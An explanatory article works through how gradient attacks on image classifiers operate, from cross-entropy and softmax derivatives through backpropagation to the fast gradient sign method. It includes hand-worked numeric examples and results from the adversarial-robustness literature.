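# How gradient attacks on image classifiers work: from the loss through the logits to the pixels

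## What is a gradient attack on a classifier's input?

A gradient attack uses an image classifier's own derivatives to find a slight change to an image that makes the classifier get it wrong. The attacker needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on a given image. Using the classifier's weights, the attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, then shifts the pixels in the directions that raise it. An input deliberately changed in a slight way to make a classifier get it wrong is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a person to see. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes machine-learning systems as still vulnerable, with examples that include vision systems mistaking stop signs for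 speed limit signs.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. A grey image h pixels high and w pixels wide is a list of h × w brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and a colour image has three values per pixel. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals at 28 by 28 pixels, is therefore a list of 784 numbers. The list is usually written as x.

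A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, written z, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. In a neural network, the function is a chain of layers, most of which multiply their input by a table of weights set during training, add constants and apply a simple nonlinear function.

A classifier small enough to work by hand has two pixels, three classes (A, B and C) and no hidden layers:

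z_A = 4x_1 − x_2

z_B = −x_1 + 4x_2

z_C = 2x_1 − 3x_2

Take the image x = (0.6, 0.4), whose true class is A. Its logits are 2, 1 and 0, so the classifier is right.

Logits can be any size and sign. Softmax is the function that turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In the example, the probabilities are 0.665 for A, 0.245 for B and 0.090 for C. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the logits and the probabilities give the same label.

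The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the labelled class y:

L = −ln p_y

In this example, the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.408. The loss is close to zero when the classifier assigns nearly all its probability to the right class, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The margin skips the probabilities and compares logits directly:

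m = z_y − (largest z_i among the other classes)

The classifier's label is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The example has a margin of 2 − 1 = 1.

### Moving the pixels instead of the weights

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that can change. In the example, raising x_1 from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers the loss from 0.408 to 0.394, while raising x_2 from 0.40 to 0.41 instead increases the loss to 0.418. The input gradient at the starting image consists of the slopes per unit of brightness, about −1.4 for x_1 and +1.0 for x_2. To increase the loss, an attacker would darken x_1 and brighten x_2. Lowering x_1 by 0.15 and raising x_2 by 0.15 gives the image (0.45, 0.55), with logits 1.25, 1.75 and −0.75. The loss is now 1.024, the margin is −0.5 and the label is B.

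Training uses the same kind of slope on different quantities. An optimiser holds the images still and moves the weights so that the loss falls, whereas an attacker holds the weights still and moves the image so that the loss rises. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, write the two problems in nearly the same form:

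Training: minimise L(θ, x, y) over the weights θ

Attack: maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over the perturbations δ in Δ

The perturbation δ is the list of changes the attacker adds to the pixels, and Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. The attacker must usually also keep every value of x + δ between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.

The two problems can also be nested. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a robust classifier as one whose weights minimise the highest loss the attacker can cause. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training, in which the defender trains the network on attacked images.

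### The attacker's budget, knowledge and goal

Without a limit on δ the attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and the dog label would be no mistake. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and its meaning depends on how one measures the size of a change. The two usual measures are

ℓ∞: the largest |δ_i| over all pixel values

ℓ2: √(δ_1² + δ_2² + … + δ_n²)

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. The perturbation (−0.15, +0.15) above has size 0.15 in ℓ∞ and 0.212 in ℓ2.

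The attacker in that example needed a large ε because there were only two pixels to change. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and each image has 3,072 values. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) use what they call the standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255. This is about 0.031, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, so a value of ε means little without its measure. Neither measure matches human eyesight exactly. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) use both, along with a count of changed pixels, and decline to say which is best.

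The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and any defence around it, and so can compute the gradient directly. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) distinguish this from gray-box attacks, where the attacker may know the type of model and trains a substitute on similar data, and from black-box attacks, where the attacker mostly sends queries and reads the answers. Few real attackers have the weights of the system they want to fool, but researchers assume white-box access because it gives the worst case and because secrecy is weak protection. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker can train a substitute by querying the target, attack the substitute, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the target.

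Finally, the attacker chooses a goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance, and the natural way to do this is to minimise the cross-entropy loss for that label. (Biggio and Roli call these error-generic and error-specific attacks, since security researchers had already used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.) Targeted attacks are harder. In the small classifier, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 is enough to change the label from A to B, but not to C, because the gap between the logits of A and C is 2x_1 + 2x_2, which is still 1.4 when both pixels are 0.15 darker.

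### Why the loss is only a stand-in

An attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong label. Suppose the error is 0 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong. A small enough change to the image (0.6, 0.4) leaves the label at A and the error at 0. The error is similarly constant around almost every image, because it changes only at the boundary between two classes. Its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixels. Attackers increase the cross-entropy loss instead, because it changes smoothly with the pixels.

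Training has long used the loss in place of the error, and there the substitution comes with a guarantee. When the classifier picks a wrong label, the true class has at most half the probability, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. The share of wrong labels therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.693, and driving the average loss towards zero also drives the share of wrong labels towards zero. Robey and colleagues observe that the guarantee does not carry over to an attacker, who tries to raise the loss, because raising an upper limit on the error need not raise the error.

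The range of losses at which the label could be either right or wrong depends on the number of classes, K. Below ln 2 the label is certainly right. Above ln K it is certainly wrong, because the true class has less than an equal share of the probability and some other class must have more. With two classes these limits coincide, but with ten the uncertain range runs from 0.693 to 2.303. Following an example that Robey and colleagues give in general form, suppose a ten-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The label is right and the loss is 2.207. If, for a second image, it gives the true class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, the label is wrong, yet the loss is only 0.713. An attacker who ranks images by loss will prefer the first image, even though the classifier still labels it correctly.

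This can make an attack fail even when the attacker finds the highest loss within the budget. Robey and colleagues build a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes whose logits are −x_2, −x_1 and x_1. At the point (0, −1), the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. Within an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, the loss is highest at (0, −0.2), where it rises from 0.551 to 0.970. The logits there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the correct class still has the highest logit and the label does not change. Moving the same distance diagonally, to about (0.57, −0.43), gives an adversarial example with a lower loss of 0.920. The logits there are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class.

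This case was chosen to show that the failure is possible, so it isn't evidence of how common the failure is. The margin avoids the ambiguity because its sign alone determines whether the label is right.

### Where the method came from

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the research to 2004, when work on spam filters showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a message past a linear classifier. An attacker hardly needs calculus against a linear model, because the weights show which words count most. Nonlinear models looked safer. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on 0.025% of the files. They attributed the low success rate to the nonlinear transformation, which they thought was hard to invert.

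Biggio and Roli recall reading that result and asking what would happen if the attack were built for a nonlinear model. The gradient of the classification function already gives the direction in which the output changes fastest, so no inversion is needed. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, turned this into an algorithm in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), which first appeared at a conference in 2013. The algorithm follows the gradient of the classifier's score downhill from "malicious" towards "legitimate", and pulls the sample back whenever it moves beyond a maximum distance from the original. On PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier before deep networks.

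Neural networks seemed to hold up much better in the same tests. Their output was so flat far from the decision boundary that the gradient was close to zero, and for most of the malicious files the attack stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack evaded the networks far more often. Adversarial examples had existed all along, but the gradient was too small to lead the original attack to them. Researchers call this gradient masking when a defence causes it.

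Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a study of what deep networks learn. They fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation, measured in ℓ2, that would produce it, rather than fixing a budget and maximising the loss. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label. They used L-BFGS, which takes many gradient evaluations, and had to repeat the run with different weightings to find the best weighting.

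"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports adversarial examples for every sample tried, on every network studied. Chance could not explain the errors, which depended on the direction of the perturbation. For one small MNIST network, perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

Searching for the smallest perturbation is a good way to study how sensitive a network is, but Biggio and Roli think it models an attacker poorly. An attacker who can make perturbations up to size ε has no reason to stop just across the decision boundary, where a slight adjustment by the defender would undo the attack. They will use the full ε to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Fixing ε and maximising the loss therefore models this attacker better.

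Repeated L-BFGS runs were too slow to supply a network with new adversarial examples throughout training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with one gradient computation and one step of size ε in every pixel. This attack, called the fast gradient sign method, was fast enough for that purpose.

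## How does the chain rule carry the gradient from the loss to each pixel?

The fast gradient sign method and most of the white-box attacks that followed it use the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel. The pixels determine the logits, the logits determine the probabilities, and the probability of the labelled class determines the loss. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of the steps along each route from a pixel to the loss. Where there are several routes, it adds their products.

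A linear classifier with four pixels and three classes is large enough to show every step:

z_A = 2x_1 + x_3 + x_4

z_B = 2x_2 + x_3

z_C = x_1 − x_4

The image is a uniform grey, x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and its true class is A. The logits are 2 for A and 1.5 and 0 for the other two classes, so the classifier is right by a margin of 0.5. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities of 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078, and the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.574, or 0.555.

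### From the loss to the logits

Raising one logit changes every probability, because all the probabilities share a denominator. Write S for that denominator, Σ_j exp(z_j), so that p_i = exp(z_i) / S. The slope of S with respect to z_j is exp(z_j), and the quotient rule gives one result for a class's own logit and another for any other logit:

∂p_i/∂z_i = [exp(z_i) · S − exp(z_i) · exp(z_i)] / S² = p_i(1 − p_i)

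∂p_i/∂z_j = [0 − exp(z_i) · exp(z_j)] / S² = −p_i p_j, for j ≠ i

In the example, the probability of A rises by 0.245 per unit of z_A. It falls by 0.200 per unit of z_B and by 0.045 per unit of z_C.

The loss is −ln p_y, where y is the labelled class, and its slope with respect to p_y is −1/p_y. Multiplying this by the softmax slopes gives

∂L/∂z_y = −(1/p_y) · p_y(1 − p_y) = p_y − 1

∂L/∂z_k = −(1/p_y) · (−p_y p_k) = p_k, for k ≠ y

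A one-hot label puts both results in one formula. It is a list with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class, so its entry y_k is 1 or 0. The logit gradient is then

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

or p − y for short. In the example it is (0.574 − 1, 0.348, 0.078), which is (−0.426, 0.348, 0.078). Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, set out this derivation in full and credit it to a 1997 conference paper by Dunne and Campbell.

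The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the same gradient in fewer steps by substituting softmax into the loss before differentiating. The loss becomes ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y. The first term has slope p_k with respect to logit k, and the second has slope −1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) gives the gradient for labels that are not one-hot, which reduces to p − y whenever the label's entries sum to one, as they do for a label of 0.9 for one class and 0.05 for each of two others.

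The factor 1/p_y from the logarithm cancels the factor p_y from softmax. As the classifier becomes more wrong and p_y falls toward 0, the logarithm gets steeper without limit, but softmax gets flatter at the same rate, so every entry of the logit gradient stays between −1 and 1.

The entries also sum to zero, because the probabilities and the label each sum to one. Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged. The loss therefore depends only on the differences between logits. The sum of the entries is the slope of the loss when all the logits rise together, so it must be zero.

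The entry for the labelled class is therefore −(1 − p_y), and the entries for the other classes are positive, sum to 1 − p_y, and are proportional to their probabilities. In the example, the positive entries sum to 0.426, with 82% from B and 18% from C. Raising this loss mostly pushes the image towards B, even though the attacker in an untargeted attack doesn't specify a class.

### From the logits to the pixels

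Each logit has a slope with respect to each pixel. The table of all these slopes is the Jacobian, J, with one row per class and one column per pixel. For a linear layer the Jacobian is simply the table of weights, as *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out, so the example's Jacobian is

A: (2, 0, 1, 1)

B: (0, 2, 1, 0)

C: (1, 0, 0, −1)

A pixel can reach the loss through every logit, so its slope is a sum over the classes:

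∂L/∂x_j = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) · ∂z_k/∂x_j

For all the pixels at once,

∇_x L = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇_x z_k = Jᵀ(p − y)

Here ∇_x z_k is the pixel gradient of logit k, which is row k of the Jacobian. Jᵀ is the Jacobian with its rows and columns swapped. It takes a list with one number per class and returns a list with one number per pixel. Multiplying each row of the example's Jacobian by its entry in the logit gradient and adding up the columns gives the input gradient:

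| Class | p_k − y_k | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.426 | −0.852 | 0 | −0.426 | −0.426 |
| B | 0.348 | 0 | 0.696 | 0.348 | 0 |
| C | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0 | 0 | −0.078 |
| Input gradient | | −0.774 | 0.696 | −0.078 | −0.504 |

We can check the gradient by changing one pixel slightly. Raising x_1 from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 0.555 to 0.547. This drop of about 0.008 is close to the 0.0077 calculated from the gradient.

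The attacker should darken x_1, which supports A most strongly, and brighten x_2, which supports only B. Darkening x_4 lowers A's logit and raises C's. The slope for x_3 is small because this pixel has the same weight in A and B, so changing it moves both logits by the same amount. Darkening it raises the loss slightly, because C's probability rises while A's and B's fall. But the margin between A and B stays the same, so the image comes no closer to being classified as B.

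Leaving out the sum over classes changes the input gradient. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, write the chain rule from loss to logits to input, then describe the input gradient as directly proportional to the logit gradient of a single class. Using class A alone in the example would give (−0.852, 0, −0.426, −0.426). That assigns no influence to x_2, which has the second-largest slope, and makes x_3 look more than five times as influential as it is. The shorthand is safe only when the labelled class's entry is zero, because its probability is then 1, every other entry is also zero, and the whole input gradient vanishes.

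Because the entries sum to zero, the labelled class's row can also be shared out among its rivals:

∇_x L = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇_x z_k − ∇_x z_y)

Each bracket is the gradient of one rival's logit minus the true class's logit. It is (−2, 2, 0, −1) for B and (−1, 0, −1, −2) for C. The cross-entropy gradient is the sum of these two vectors, weighted by 0.348 and 0.078 respectively, so it combines the direction toward B with the direction toward C.

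### Computing the product without the table

In a deep network the Jacobian is no longer a table of weights that the attacker can look up. It is the product of the Jacobians of the separate layers. If layer 1 reads the pixels and layer M produces the logits, then

J = J_M ⋯ J_2 J_1

∇_x L = J_1ᵀ J_2ᵀ ⋯ J_Mᵀ (p − y)

The multiplications give the same answer from either end, but starting at the right takes far less computation. Each step then multiplies a table by a list, which produces another list to use at the next layer down. Starting at the left would require multiplying tables by tables.

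Even a single layer's Jacobian can be unwieldy. The network that Tuna and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 is small by current standards, but its second layer takes in 32,768 values and produces 65,536, so that layer's full Jacobian would have about 2.1 billion entries and fill 8.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. The layer has only 18,432 weights, not counting biases.

Backpropagation uses a rule for each type of layer that takes the slopes of the loss at the layer's output and returns the slopes at its input. The forward pass runs the image through the network, stores the intermediate values and ends with the logits. The backward pass starts with p − y and applies the layers' rules in reverse order until it reaches the pixels. The result is a vector–Jacobian product, and *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) notes that one forward and one backward evaluation produce it for the whole network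 without computing the Jacobian.

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same product as the gradient of a weighted sum of the outputs. In the example, one can hold the three numbers in the logit gradient fixed and differentiate

−0.426z_A + 0.348z_B + 0.078z_C

The slope of this sum with respect to x_1 is −0.426 × 2 + 0.078 × 1, or −0.774, as in the table. Software that can differentiate a single number can therefore compute the product for any weights on the logits.

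Gradient attacks use an existing method, reverse-mode automatic differentiation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, reports that researchers often cite Linnainmaa's 1970 work as the first published description of this method, and that Rumelhart and colleagues made backpropagation famous in 1986. Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The same recursion also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which attackers need, although *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) remarks that it is typically not needed outside generative modelling.

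### What each layer does to the signal

The backward pass carries a list of slopes, called the signal, from the loss towards the pixels. A linear layer with weight matrix W multiplies this signal by Wᵀ. The layer's added constants don't affect this step because they don't change with the input. If a value feeds several units in the next layer, its slope is the sum of those units' slopes, each multiplied by the weight connecting the value to that unit.

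A convolutional layer slides a filter, which is a small table of weights, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The layer is still linear, but many of its weights are zero and the rest are repeated. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) writes out the case of a 3 by 3 filter on a 4 by 4 image. The filter fits in four positions, so the layer is a table with 4 rows and 16 columns, and each row holds the nine filter weights and seven zeros. The backward pass multiplies by the transpose of this table, which turns the slopes for the four outputs into slopes for the sixteen pixels. A corner pixel gets one contribution because the filter covers it in only one position, while each of the four central pixels is covered in all four positions and gets four.

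Software does not build this table either. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the backward step is itself a convolution. The software pads the signal with zeros, rotates the filter by 180 degrees and slides it across the padded signal. The step therefore takes about as much computation as the forward convolution.

Simple nonlinear functions sit between the linear layers and act on one value at a time. *ZNN* (2015), a paper on training three-dimensional convolutional networks, gives the rule for all of them, which is to multiply each entry of the signal by the function's slope at the input it received on the forward pass. The most common such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the multiplication leaves an entry of the signal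 unchanged if the input was positive and sets it to zero if the input was negative. The slope is undefined at exactly zero, where software usually uses 0.

The input gradient is correct for very small changes, but it carries no information about a ReLU unit that is currently off. Suppose the worked classifier also had one hidden unit, h = max(0, x_2 + x_3 − 1.2), that added 5h to the logit of B. For the grey image, the sum inside is −0.2, so h is 0 and the logits stay at 2, 1.5 and 0. In the backward pass, the slope of the loss with respect to h is 5 × 0.348, or 1.74, which is larger than any entry in the input gradient, but the ReLU multiplies it by zero. The input gradient is therefore the same as it would be without the unit, and an attack that follows it would darken x_3. Yet brightening x_2 and x_3 by 0.15 each would switch the unit on and raise B's logit to 2.45, above A's 2.15.

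Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, treats the signal similarly. According to *ZNN*, the backward pass sends each slope only to the position that held the largest value in the patch.

Older networks often used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−a)), in place of the ReLU. Biggio and colleagues wrote out the chain rule for a network with one hidden layer of sigmoids and a sigmoid output. If s is the output, δ_k is hidden unit k, w_k is the weight from that unit to the output and v_ki is its weight for input i, then

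∂s/∂x_i = s(1 − s) Σ_k w_k δ_k(1 − δ_k) v_ki

A sigmoid's slope, s(1 − s), is never more than 0.25, and it shrinks towards zero as the output s approaches 0 or 1. This factor multiplies the whole sum. When the network gives a file a score of 0.999 for "malicious", the slope for every feature is therefore multiplied by about 0.001. This flatness stopped their first attack on neural networks after a few steps.

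Many classifiers also normalise the image before the first layer, subtracting a mean μ from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation σ. Subtracting μ doesn't change the gradient, but dividing the pixel value by σ also divides the gradient by σ. With σ = 0.25, the gradient with respect to the original pixel is four times the gradient with respect to the normalised one.

An attacker who perturbs the normalised values directly must also convert the budget ε. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.125 after division by 0.25, and someone who forgets the conversion will use only a quarter of the allowed change and overestimate the classifier's robustness. Including the normalisation in the differentiated function avoids the problem, because the backward pass then ends at the original pixels.

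### What one gradient costs

An attacker without backpropagation could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring the loss again. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* counts one evaluation per input plus one for the starting point, which comes to 3,073 runs of the network for a single CIFAR-10 image. The book recommends the method mainly for testing gradient code and for functions that have few inputs and unknown workings.

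Backpropagation needs at most a fixed multiple of the computation used to evaluate the loss, however many pixels there are. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the cheap gradient principle. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* gives a guaranteed limit of 6 for this ratio and a typical value of 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* gives 4 to 5. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* also reports timings for a thermodynamics formula with 50 inputs. Computing the gradient with the reverse method, which backpropagation uses, took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula, while estimating it numerically took 28.6 times as long.

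For an image classifier, computing one attack gradient takes roughly as much work as two forward passes, compared with three for a training step on the same image. Most of the network's running time is in linear and convolutional layers, where the backward step for the input takes about as much work as the forward step. In training, the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, according to *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020), because each layer computes one gradient for its input and another for its weights. An attacker can skip the gradient for the weights.

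Most attacks repeat the gradient calculation. Croce and Hein introduce a step-by-step attack that uses one forward and one backward pass per step, and they run it for 100 steps. Attacking one image this way takes about as much computation as classifying 200 images, so researchers can attack thousands of test images in a routine evaluation.

Computing the gradient takes more memory than classification alone. The backward pass depends on which ReLU inputs were positive and which value in each max-pooling patch was the largest, so the software keeps the intermediate values until the backward pass has used them. When memory is short, the software can store only some of these values and recompute the rest, which is called checkpointing.

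An attacker who wants the whole Jacobian can compute it one row at a time. Starting the backward pass with a 1 for one class and a 0 for the others gives that class's row, so ten classes need ten backward passes but only one forward pass. The Jacobian saliency map attack, an early targeted attack, used the whole Jacobian to pick the two most useful input features at each step. Katzir and Elovici judge this attack impractical for ImageNet, which contains much larger photographs, because of the computation it requires.

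### Which part the attacker can choose

The product Jᵀ(p − y) has one factor for the network and one for the loss. The Jacobian J depends on the weights and the image, and would be the same for any loss. The formula p − y follows from softmax and cross-entropy alone, and Katzir and Elovici note that it holds for every architecture. Its value depends on the network's output probabilities, but anyone with the logits and the label can compute it without the weights.

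The attacker cannot change the Jacobian at a given image without changing the classifier, but can start the backward pass with any list of numbers, one per class. The defender trained the network with cross-entropy, but the attacker need not differentiate the same loss or use the true label. The attacker can reuse the same stored forward pass for every list.

Changing only the label can change the attack. Suppose the attacker wants the worked classifier to output B, and so minimises the cross-entropy loss for B. The logit gradient becomes (0.574, −0.652, 0.078), and the same Jacobian turns it into an input gradient of (1.226, −1.304, −0.078, 0.496). Moving against this gradient still darkens x_1 and x_4 and brightens x_2, but it also brightens x_3, which the untargeted attack darkened. Darkening x_3 would shift probability from A and B to C, which helps when the aim is only to make A less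 likely but not when it is to make B more likely.

Whatever weights the attacker chooses for the logits, the input gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian. A CIFAR-10 image can change in 3,072 independent directions, but at any one image the gradients of all possible losses on the ten logits span at most ten dimensions, or at most nine for losses that depend only on differences between logits, such as cross-entropy. A deep network's Jacobian changes as the image changes, so an attack that takes several steps can reach directions that were not available at the start.

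The separation also helps to explain why an attack's input gradient is zero. If the classifier is so confident that p − y rounds to zero, the Jacobian may still be nonzero, and a different loss can recover a useful gradient from it. If the zeros come from inside the network, for example because every ReLU in a layer is off or because a defence rounds the pixel values, the Jacobian is zero and changing the loss will not help.

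## Why does one step along the gradient's sign fool a network?

The input gradient gives the slope of the loss for each pixel. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, however steep the slope. If the loss is linear, meaning that its slopes stay the same as the pixels change, this step raises the loss as much as an ℓ∞ budget allows.

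### The best step for a linear loss

Write g for the input gradient at the original image. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n

The right-hand side is the linearised loss. An ℓ∞ budget keeps each δ_i between −ε and ε regardless of what happens to the other pixels, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term g_iδ_i can never exceed ε|g_i|, and it reaches that value when δ_i is ε for a positive slope and −ε for a negative one. The best step and the resulting gain are therefore

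δ = ε · sign(g)

gain = ε(|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_n|)

The requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1 also applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can clip any value outside this range.

An ℓ2 budget limits the length of the whole perturbation δ to ε, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches this limit only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best ℓ2 step is therefore ε · g/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂. This step changes each pixel in proportion to its slope.

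In the worked example, the input gradient is (−0.774, 0.696, −0.078, −0.504), so the sign step brightens x_2 and darkens the other three pixels. With ε = 0.1, the grey image becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and the logits are 1.6, 1.6 and 0, a tie between A and B. With ε = 0.15, the image becomes (0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.35), the logits are 1.40, 1.65 and 0, and the classifier predicts B.

The absolute slopes sum to 2.052, so the linearised loss gives an estimated gain of 0.308 for the larger step. The true gain is 0.374, from 0.555 to 0.929. Although the estimate is too low, no other perturbation within the budget gives a higher loss, because each pixel's slope has the same sign for every image this classifier can receive.

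The sign step with ε = 0.15 has an ℓ2 length of 0.30 and puts B ahead of A by 0.25. An ℓ2 step of the same length changes the pixels by −0.200, +0.180, −0.020 and −0.130. It puts B ahead by 0.39, but it moves x_1 and x_2 further than the ℓ∞ budget allows. When the ℓ2 step is shrunk to fit that budget, it puts B ahead by only 0.17.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the attack from an argument about linear models. An ordinary image file stores 8 bits per value and so discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not react to changes that small. But suppose a linear score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes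 by more than ε.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because the effects of individual pixels mostly cancel. If all n weights have size m, adding or subtracting ε at random typically changes the score by about εm√n. The sign step therefore has √n times the effect, or 28 times for an MNIST digit and about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise of ±ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

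Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they are linear enough for the same argument to apply. Designers choose units such as the ReLU partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train. When the researchers moved one MNIST digit along the sign direction, the logits changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This counted against an earlier idea that extreme nonlinearity scatters adversarial examples in tiny pockets. Using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner later found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9.

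The argument from dimension assumes, however, that the average weight m does not shrink as the image gets larger. If m falls in proportion to 1/n, the change εmn stays constant and a larger image is no easier to attack. The attack's success depends on how the change in the score compares with the margin, and the number of pixels alone doesn't determine that. The advantage over random noise remains, since it doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

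Linear units alone don't make a network vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on adversarial examples, and its error under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Standard training doesn't require a network's function to stay constant around each training image, but they point out that a network with a hidden layer can represent such a function, while a purely linear model cannot.

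Their evidence that nonlinear models are safer is weaker. They tested a radial basis function network, whose score for a class falls as the image moves away from a stored point. It still misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, though its average confidence in these mistakes was only 1.2%. They call such networks resistant because of this low confidence, but an application that uses only the label would still be wrong on more than half of these digits. When they tried to build deeper models of this type that were nonlinear enough to resist, the models had high error on the training images.

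### The 2014 results and how they look now

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step is exactly the worst case. The loss depends on the image only through one weighted sum, so its slope with respect to each pixel never changes sign. The attack raised one model's error in distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked classifiers with ten classes, including maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

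| Classifier | Test images | ε | Error | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On MNIST's scale from 0 to 1, the budget of 0.25 is about 64/255, eight times the 8/255 now standard for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that the digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them easily. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable with a budget in ordinary pixel values.

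A single sign step can also fool an undefended vision transformer, a more recent kind of network than the convolutional networks of 2014. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), one step of 8/255 reduces a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.28% to 22.58%. A step eight times as long reduces it only to 12.67%, so moving further in the same direction adds little.

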